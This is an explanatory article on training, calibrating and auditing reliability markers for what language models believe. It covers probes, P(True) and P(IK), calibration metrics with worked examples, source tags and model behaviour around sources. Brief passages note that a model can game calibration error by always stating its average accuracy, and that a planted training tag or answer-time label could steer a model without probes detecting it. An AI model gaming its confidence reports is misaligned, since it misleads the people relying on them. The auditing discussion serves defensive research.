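# Reliability markers for what a language model believes: training, calibrating and auditing them

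## What a reliability marker is and how it is scored

A reliability marker is a learned signal, either inside a language model or in the text it produces, that separates the claims worth trusting from the rest. Such a signal would be useful because a model's wording carries little information about its accuracy. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* When a model completes the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it draws on a lot of training text about Obama and writes "Honolulu". When it completes the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, about whom it has stored nothing useful, it may write "Portland". Both answers are bare city names in the same tone, so a reader who sees only the text can't tell that "Portland" is a guess.

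A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer, and uses those from the last layer to produce a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are the fixed parameters that determine this computation. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue this training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they score answers the model produces and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A stored belief is a claim that the model has absorbed into its weights and relies on when it answers without documents at hand. Training doesn't write these claims into a table where someone could look them up.

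Researchers can get a marker in several ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, such as whether the answer is correct. They can use the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, word or special token next to the answer. These signals don't all measure the same thing. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) recorded four such signals on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that they moved in different directions after a single follow-up message from the user.

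### Four things a marker might certify

"Reliable" can mean that a claim is true, that the model will give the same answer again, that the claim came from a good source, or that the model has seen the subject before. Users mostly want truth, but it is the hardest of the four to label, so developers may build a marker on consistency, source quality or familiarity instead. These often coincide with truth, but a marker is meant to help in the cases where they don't.

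A model can be consistent but wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each law-school admission question five times. Frontier models missed few questions, but on those they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. A model can also be inconsistent but usually right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it will rarely repeat itself but will be right about three times in four. A probe trained on correctness may also end up tracking consistency. The score from Tran's probe on Qwen2.5-7B rose on wrong answers that the model kept when asked again, though on four other models the pattern did not hold up on new questions.

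A marker based on the quality of a claim's source can rate a false claim highly, because good sources contain some false claims. Encyclopedias printed before 2006, for example, listed Pluto as the ninth planet. Unreliable sources also contain true claims, as when a conspiracy forum correctly names Paris as the capital of France. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes calibration from attribution. A user can learn from calibration how far to trust an answer, and from attribution what the answer is based on, since attribution traces it to the training examples that influenced it.

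Familiarity with a subject is easy to mistake for knowledge of a particular fact about it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes directions in a model's activations that respond to whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for entities it didn't know. The signal therefore affects whether the model answers, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right. A model may well complete the sentence about Obama with "Chicago" because that name often appears next to his in the training text. Cheang and colleagues found that such errors were concentrated on well-known subjects. When they divided subjects into three groups by popularity, these errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% about the least popular. Probes had little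 success distinguishing them from correct answers. A marker of familiarity would therefore give high scores to answers about the subjects where these errors are most common.

### When an internal signal counts as a belief

Saying that a signal shows what a model believes is a stronger claim than saying that it predicts errors. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for the stronger claim: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a signal meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief.

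Accuracy requires the signal to be right on claims where one would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well, and a signal that is mostly wrong can't explain that. A marker is therefore tested on settled facts whose truth the testers know. But on settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by the scientific community, and a marker for one of those would pass the same test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published method for training truth probes that had exceeded 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

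Coherence requires related claims to get related marks. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.95, then "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.05, and a rewording that keeps the meaning should get the same mark as the original. Compound claims must also get consistent marks, so "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should never get a higher mark than either half. Anyone can check coherence without knowing which claims are true, so the test is easy to run, but it is also weak. On the coherence benchmark *JevBench* (2026), a reference model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers scores 89.4 out of 100. Real models also fall short of full coherence, but perhaps not by much. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence, but it also reports that the probabilities generally needed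 only modest adjustments to reach the nearest coherent set.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the signal work across subjects. A probe fitted on sentences about cities should also work for drug doses, and a stated 80% should mean the same in chemistry as in football. Without uniformity, nobody could use a marker on questions whose answers are still unknown, which is a large part of the reason for wanting one. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a pragmatic condition. A model might track truth piecemeal, with a different internal code for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth to read. They see weak evidence of piecemeal tracking in an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, where the direction encoding truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

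The use requirement is that the model draws on the signal when it produces its output, and the way to test this is to intervene on the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out into the rain. An experimenter then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the altered state. If systematic interventions change nothing, the probe may have picked up information that is in the activations but that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

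A reliability marker doesn't need to meet all four conditions. For deciding which answers to check, accuracy and uniformity would be enough, and a signal computed by a separate program would work as well as one from inside the model. Use matters for determining whether a model's report of its confidence comes from the internal state it supposedly describes. A perfect reading of belief would be a bad marker when the model has firmly absorbed a falsehood, because the reading would be high when a reliability marker should be low.

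### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

Numerical marks can be judged on two largely separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the marks match how often the claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims marked 0.8 should be true. Discrimination is how well the marks rank true claims above false ones, regardless of the scale.

Suppose there are $N$ claims, and claim $i$ has the mark $p_i$ and the truth value $y_i$ (1 if true, 0 if false). To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the claims into $M$ groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar marks, takes the gap between the average mark and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

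$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between mark and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher mark; AUROC is how often the bet wins. By the usual convention a tie counts as half a win. With $p^+$ for the mark of a random true claim and $p^-$ for that of a random false one:

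$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

A marker that ranks perfectly scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

For example, suppose a marker gives 0.9 to five claims, of which four are true, and 0.6 to five others, of which two are true. The first group is 80% true, a gap of 0.1, and the second is 40% true, a gap of 0.2. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average gap, 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group contributes four squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, and the second contributes two of 0.16 and three of 0.36. The total is 2.25, or 0.225 per claim. For AUROC, the six true claims and four false ones form 24 true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher mark in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the false claim has the higher mark in 2. Each tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

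Other markers on the same ten claims score as follows.

| Marks given to the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten claims | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.71 |

The marker that gives 0.6 to every claim is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten claims are true, but it is useless for telling the true claims from the false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can game the ECE this way, pushing it towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. AUROC measures only how well the marks rank the claims, so it misses miscalibration. Marks of 0.99 and 0.98 get the same AUROC as 0.8 and 0.4, though anyone who took the first pair at face value would be badly misled. The Brier score penalises both faults but combines them in one number. Miscalibration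 accounts for 0.025 of the original marker's 0.225, and the remaining 0.20 would stay whatever numbers the two groups were given.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the marks had been 0.7 and 0.5, the upper group's marks would be 0.1 too low and the lower group's 0.1 too high, for an ECE of 0.1. If all ten claims were in one bin, the two errors would cancel and the ECE would be 0. Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width. Because binning varies in this way, small differences in ECE between papers mean very little.

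Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. That is right for someone who has to act on a stated 80%, but calibration is probably easier to repair. Anyone with a batch of checked claims can change 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4, but no renumbering of the two groups will raise the AUROC above 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that calibration looked very poor in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that flattening all the probabilities by the same factor largely fixed it on three tests.

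Developers of large models rarely publish either kind of score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration rather than a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

### P(True) and P(IK)

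Two early markers come from Kadavath and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2022 studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), estimates whether an answer is correct. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and sat near 50%. With twenty examples they became reasonably calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model several of its own sampled answers. The second marker, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. The team drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20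 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, with an extra output added, to predict the label. On new trivia questions this gave an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which was not in the training data, the marker still ranked questions well, with an even higher AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities did not carry over. The Brier score was 0.194, and it dropped to 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. On a story-completion test even the ranking was poor, with an AUROC of 0.606, and the Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 0.5 every time. The team concluded that P(IK) generalised only partially.

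P(True) is still in use, but it tends to work less well on errors that a model repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 across models and datasets when the wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but from 0.53 to 0.75 when a model repeated the same wrong answer in all 15 samples.

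Kadavath and colleagues also noted in a footnote that P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They compared two models of similar ability but different training data, and found each slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They took saved snapshots of a model from different points in its training and kept only the questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another got wrong. Because the question is the same for both snapshots, a marker that measures only its difficulty cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one. They tested two markers on Marin 8B, an open model, using quiz questions from *Jeopardy*. One marker was based on the probability of the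 model's own answer, and the other was trained directly on the snapshots under test. They scored 0.886 and 0.890 AUROC respectively on the full set of questions, but 0.760 and 0.825 on the questions where the snapshots differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that many confidence functions fit any one snapshot well, but only some keep working once the model's knowledge has changed.

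## Marking reliability while the facts are being learned

P(True) and P(IK) both rely on a model that has already learned its facts. A developer can also add signs of reliability earlier, in the training text. The simplest is a source tag, a string such as a web address that indicates where the attached text comes from or how reliable it is. Wikipedia articles are probably more useful than posts on the anonymous forum 4chan for predicting other text. A model that detected this difference might learn more from the next Wikipedia article than from the next 4chan post.

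### Source tags and implicit meta-learning

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea with tags that had no meaning of their own. They took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, on gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random alias, so a question about Cleopatra became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked the aliases to the names. Each contained a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Questions and definitions never appeared in the same example, so the model could benefit from a definition only by applying what it had learned from one example to another.

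The team fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B in two stages. In stage 1, the definitions for 1,000 people carried the first tag and agreed with the questions and answers, so the answers about each alias were true of the person named in its definition. The definitions for another 1,000 people carried the second tag and disagreed with the questions and answers. For example, a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody who lived in the UK. Stage 2 contained only definitions, for people and aliases that were new to the model. The team then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition carried. Stage 2 held no evidence against either group of definitions, so any difference in accuracy between the tags had to come from what the model had learned about them in stage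 1.

The model did better on aliases that the reliable tag had introduced than on the others. The margin was small but statistically significant over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases, and it was wider when the team asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to reproduce the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much the model used a definition in its answers rather than how well it memorised the text. The team calls the effect implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because stage 1 changed how the model learned from later text, and implicit because ordinary training produced it.

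The effect depended on how accurate the tags had been in stage 1. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags, and the gap grew as their accuracy rose. At 95% accuracy, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A source tag that is nearly always right can therefore lead a model to absorb the source's occasional errors.

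The effect also depended on word order, generally appearing only when the name came last in the definition. This is probably because of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. The test questions gave the alias and needed facts about the person, so the alias had to come before the name in training. Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. In T5-3B, which has a different architecture, two-stage training produced the effect on the questions about people but not on a second dataset about films and books. Larger batches (more examples between one update of the weights and the next) weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when a single batch held almost the whole dataset.

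The team also trained a very small model from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stood for numbers. The effect still appeared, though weakly, so it doesn't require pre-training on ordinary text. With more training questions about each alias, the model's accuracy rose as high as 99%, and the definitions no longer made a difference. Tags may therefore matter most for facts that the model has few other ways to learn.

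In stage 2 the team gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, which remains unexplained. If stage 1 had taught the model to favour the reliable tag, it should have done worse on definitions with the new tag. If stage 1 had only taught it to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well on both. The model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one when the team trained it on all the data in one stage. Still, this experiment doesn't support the hope that tagging will make a model wary of unfamiliar sources.

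### Two proposed mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error on that example. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, learning from one also helps with the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that stage 1 brings the model to a point where the gradient for a definition with the reliable tag points the same way as the gradients for the questions about its alias, so that learning the definition also improves the answers.

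To measure this alignment, they took $n$ definitions with $k$ questions each and computed

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(\nabla \mathrm{Def}_i,\ \nabla \mathrm{QA}_{i,j}\bigr)$$

Before the model had trained on any of the stage 2 definitions, the team compared the gradient of each definition with the gradient of each of its questions. They used a similarity score that is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and averaged it over each definition's questions, then over the definitions. Alignment was already higher under the reliable tag. The squared distance between the gradients showed no difference or even the reverse, which the team attributes to the reliable tag's gradients being longer.

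It is less clear why training would produce the alignment. Training in small batches tends to favour weights at which different batches have similar gradients, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. That fits the batch-size result, but accuracy on everything else also fell with larger batches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The second explanation, selective retrieval, concerns how the model answers questions. Suppose the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different places in its weights. During stage 1, it learns to retrieve the reliable definitions because they help it answer correctly. In stage 2, new definitions end up near the old ones with the same tag, so the model more readily retrieves the new ones tagged as reliable.

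*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the result as an inference from facts scattered through the training data, in which the reliability of the source is the hypothesis that explains the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the tags came to mean something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". They find this description helpful but don't count it as an explanation, since it would not have let them predict the result. They also replaced the tags with real words, training a model only on definitions with "is" or "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as a person's country.

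### A tag that no probe could read

If retrieval is selective, meaning that the model checks a definition's tag before deciding whether to use it, then the activations should contain some trace of the tag while the model answers. To test this, the team recorded activations after stage 1 on questions about the aliases and trained linear probes to predict which tag each alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order of tag, alias and name, the probes could not predict the tag, or even whether an alias had had a definition. Yet the model's answers showed that it had absorbed definitions with one tag more than definitions with the other.

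The probes succeeded when the team put the alias first, followed by the tag and the name. Order probably matters here for the same reason it does in the reversal curse. A model that reads "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" has to predict the tag from the alias, so it learns a link from alias to tag that a later question about the alias can activate. When the tag comes first, the model never has to predict it from the alias during training.

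Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that, with the standard order, the model probably doesn't infer at question time which tag a fact carried. They suggest a weaker version of selective retrieval, in which the model searches only where reliable definitions are stored and retrieves noise when a definition isn't there. They find this plausible, but it doesn't explain why the probes couldn't detect the noise.

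The failed probe means that a model may have learned to discount a source without keeping a record that an auditor can read. Suppose a developer trains a model on company documents, some tagged as drafts, and the model absorbs less from the drafts. If an auditor later asks about a claim from a draft, the model may give a weak or wrong answer, and a probe for "came from a draft" may find nothing, even though the tags affected what the model learned. Similarly, if somebody had created a harmful tag by teaching the model to absorb whatever followed a certain string, probes on ordinary questions might not reveal it. The auditor would do better to look for such strings in the training data, or to train a copy of the model on new made-up facts under different tags and compare what it absorbs.

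The result also matters for self-reports, because if the activations hold no readable record of a fact's source, a model that names the source may be inferring it from the subject or style of the claim. To keep the label readable, a developer could try placing the tag after the subject, since the team found both the learning effect and a successful probe with that order. However, the team used only linear probes and tested only aliases from stage 1. A more complex probe might have found the tag, and nobody has shown that the stage 2 facts behave the same way. Even a successful probe wouldn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads.

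### When a fact was learned

Models do keep a readable trace of when they learned a fact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after the other. The datasets contained the same kinds of questions about different people, 16,000 in all, again under random aliases. They then averaged the model's activations on test questions for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. Linear probes distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probes. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart.

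The model could also learn to report this information. The team took a model that had trained on two datasets in sequence and fine-tuned it to say which dataset an alias came from. On aliases left out of the fine-tuning, it was right 79.8% of the time. This is a useful precedent for reliability markers because it shows that a model can learn to report a property that nobody had labelled when it learned the facts. It doesn't show that models draw on the property in ordinary use, and the team doesn't claim that they do.

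A fact that a model learned late isn't necessarily unreliable. The model would usually learn a fact that researchers planted on purpose late, but it may also learn a correction late, after the error it corrects, as with Pluto. The experiment didn't test reliability, because none of the six datasets was less accurate than the others.

The signal is also an imprecise record of when the model learned something. When the team trained the model on an early dataset again, that dataset's average moved to the recent end of the line. Training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average towards that end. After 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, probes could still tell the first dataset from the last about 63% of the time, although the model had by then seen both equally recently. The line also roughly matches the difference between people the model has seen and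 people it hasn't, so it may partly reflect familiarity, which the previous section distinguished from knowledge. The team ruled out some simpler explanations. When they matched the two groups on activation size or on the model's confidence in its next token, the probes lost little accuracy at most positions in the text.

The signal also reflects which person a claim is about more than the claim itself. In another test, both training stages covered every person but used different questions. Probes identified the stage that had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance. Training order is therefore of little use as a reliability marker, which has to separate true from false claims about the same person.

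### Metadata in pre-training

Source tags also appear in real pre-training, though developers have mostly used them to make training more efficient. In metadata conditioning, they put information about a document, such as its web address, in front of the text. The model reads it but doesn't have to predict it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that scrambled addresses, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" in place of "en.wikipedia.org", gave the same benchmark score as real ones, 56.7. The tag therefore doesn't have to be meaningful, as in the experiments with aliases. One hypothesis in the paper is that the model learns to prioritize useful sources. But topic labels that another model wrote from the documents' contents did nearly as well, at 56.6, so the benefit may come mainly from grouping similar documents rather than from learning which sources to trust.

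Quality labels are closer to what a reliability marker needs. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pre-training, while quality scores and topics made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores can also help if the scale is finer. It trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages. With either the full address or a fine-grained quality score in front of the text, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Scores rounded to three levels didn't help in that position, and combining the address with the fine-grained score added nothing in the end. Final performance improved only slightly, from an average of 46.7 across nine benchmarks for the standard model to 47.7 with addresses and 47.3 with fine-grained scores.

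When Fan and colleagues put the score after the document and had the model predict it, even the three-level score helped, and the model matched the standard one with 80 billion tokens. This set-up is the closest this work comes to a reliability marker, because the model learns to judge a text, but it learns to judge educational value. The scores came from a small program that imitated a Llama model's ratings, on a scale from "not educational" to "highly educational", so a clear, well-organised page with a wrong date could score highly.

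Training with metadata can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial text with a known hidden structure. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring this structure from short prompts without metadata than models trained without it. With longer prompts they caught up. If the same holds for reliability, a model always trained with labels may be worse at judging a short, unlabelled claim. None of the studies in this group tested this, or measured whether metadata makes a model absorb fewer falsehoods.

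### How models treat sources now

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) argue that current models handle sources badly partly because pre-training mixes documents of all kinds without labels. Their Synthetic Media Literacy test measures how models treat documents in the prompt. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so models can't rely on stored beliefs. Each imitates the style of a particular source, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and carries a matching label. Models are instructed to disregard untrustworthy documents.

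The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable source contains the answer, and the model should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable source and an unreliable one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out claims that appear only in the unreliable source. The error rates below are for fan fiction as the unreliable source and *Britannica* as the reliable one.

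| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline when only the bad source has an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Prefer the good source in a contradiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep the bad source out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The second row shows that models can tell the sources apart, and all of them could identify the better source when asked separately. But they often didn't use that judgement when answering. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given two articles that disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. It identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still answered "I don't know". Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, apparently because they could refer back to their own judgement of the source. Larger models within a family did not reliably do better than smaller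 ones.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones seem to have the same weakness. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger and newer models are better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking account of the source. How far models changed their view correlated with the source's actual reliability at only 0.089. The models' own ratings of the sources were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. When models rated a source before changing their view, the change correlated with their rating at 0.46. So they seem to make some use of their judgement of a source once they have stated it, which fits the advantage of reasoning models on the SMeL Test.

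In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models generally preferred the more credible of two conflicting sources, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Instructions in the prompt did not fully correct this, but targeted fine-tuning worked much better.

Models also respond poorly to reliability as a number. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt to a multiple-choice question with four options said that a predictor had chosen, say, option D. It also gave the probability $r$ that the predictor was correct, and said that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D should then be multiplied by

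$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 25\%$ the factor is 1, so the prediction carries no information. At $r = 0$ the factor is 0, so the model should rule D out. Both models in the study shifted substantially towards D at both values. They also shifted further on average at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%.

These tests all use documents and hints in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model treats sources during training. But they give reason to doubt that a reliability label will have its intended effect just because the model can read it.

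### When an accurate label takes over

Even a label that is always right during training can have unwanted effects. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Every correct option carried the note "Reward: 5" and every wrong one "Reward: 0", and the target answer was always correct. In the test, they moved "Reward: 5" to a wrong option. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without the notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time. Training with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had just as strong an effect.

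An ordinary accuracy test on these questions would not have revealed the problem, because the models still got 72% to 78% right without notes. The damage was clearer on a set of mathematics questions, where their accuracy without notes fell to between 32% and 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose training notes had been right half the time. The less accurate models seem to have learned to follow the notes at the expense of solving the problems, though Jia and Wu caution that the training differed in other ways too.

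Models depended more on the notes when the notes had been more accurate in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a model followed misleading notes 5% of the time if its training notes had been right half the time, and 95% if they had always been right. An instruction to ignore the notes made almost no difference in the two models that Jia and Wu tested. The dependence also carried over to other labels. One model trained with "Reward" labels chose wrong options labelled "Quality: High" in 80% of cases.

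Something similar had already happened in the alias experiments, where a tag with 95% accuracy outweighed the evidence of the training questions. That tag was present only during training, whereas Jia and Wu's label is present when the model answers, so anyone who can write the label can choose the answer. To check for this, Jia and Wu recommend moving or removing each label while keeping the question and the correct answer fixed.

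### Symbols for certain and uncertain claims

A developer can train a model to write reliability labels instead of giving it labels to read. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes a family of models that learned to do this from the start of pre-training. The paper introduces SYNTH, a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 seed articles, nearly all from Wikipedia. Many examples in the corpus contain a question, a reasoning trace in a compact shorthand, and an answer. The shorthand includes symbols that mark claims on a scale from certain to uncertain. These symbols were part of the models' vocabulary from the beginning, unlike special tokens that developers add after pre-training.

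To produce the symbols, the developers had a large model write example traces and answers, then fine-tuned a helper model on them. The helper wrote traces for the whole corpus, using each question's source passage and one similar passage. About 20% of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the models wouldn't learn that every question has a confident answer. Nobody set the symbols by checking what the finished models knew, so a claim could count as certain because the passage clearly stated it, even if a small model would never manage to store it.

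To test the symbols, the developers asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects from the training articles. Another model split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The developers compared answers whose traces contained mostly symbols marking certainty with those whose traces contained mostly symbols marking uncertainty. The scores below give the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

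| Model size | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, of which 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The symbols carried some information about accuracy in the three larger models but none in the smallest. The smallest model made slightly fewer claims when it used uncertain symbols, 10.6 per subject instead of 11.7, but those claims were no more or less accurate. This may be because all the models learned from the same symbols, and the smallest could store too few of the facts for "certain" to indicate much about its accuracy.

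*It's All Training* describes this as calibration, but the symbols have no probabilities attached, so there is nothing to compare with the share of correct claims. The figures instead show a modest amount of discrimination. Even in the best model, only about half the claims in the "certain" answers had support, though the article neither confirmed nor contradicted many of the rest. *It's All Training* also says that the larger models separated the two groups most cleanly, but the 350-million-parameter model has the widest gap in average scores. The test compares whole answers about different subjects, so the symbols might partly reflect how familiar a subject is. Readers would want an uncertain symbol to pick out the wrong claim within an answer, but the test doesn't show whether it does.

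The largest model also often declined to answer when it had not learned about a subject. It declined on 67% of 600 subjects from outside the training articles, compared with 20% of those inside. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, declined on 7% of the outside subjects, although it had probably seen more of them. The SYNTH model's answers were less reliable on outside subjects, however. Their precision (supported claims as a share of those that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted) was 62%, compared with 82% on inside subjects.

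The developers also retrained the 600-million-parameter model without reasoning traces. Its recall of facts hardly changed, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points. The traces therefore seem to affect how the model uses what it has stored more than how much it stores. But this comparison removed the logical steps and checks along with the certainty symbols, so it can't isolate the effect of the symbols.

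## Reading a reliability signal from activations and teaching the model to state it

The developers of SYNTH set its certainty symbols without checking what the finished models knew. A developer can instead take a finished model, grade thousands of its answers, and look for a pattern in its activations that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The pattern can then serve as a marker, or it can supply the labels for training the model to state its confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does both with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers commonly train such models by rewarding correct final answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and nothing directly rewards an accurate statement of confidence.

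### Building a correctness probe

Xi and colleagues first gave each model 10,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA. They asked it to reason about both the answer and its confidence, then write the answer and a confidence number from 1 to 100. A trace consists of the reasoning, the answer and the number.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each trace right or wrong by comparing its answer with a reference. Because the probe depends on these labels, the team audited 200 graded answers. They ran a simple text comparison and read by hand the 34 answers it flagged, plus 10 others. They found that the grader had failed to extract one answer and had wrongly accepted another, which named the wrong World Cup stadium. They point out that a low error rate doesn't rule out the grader and the probe failing together on obscure subjects.

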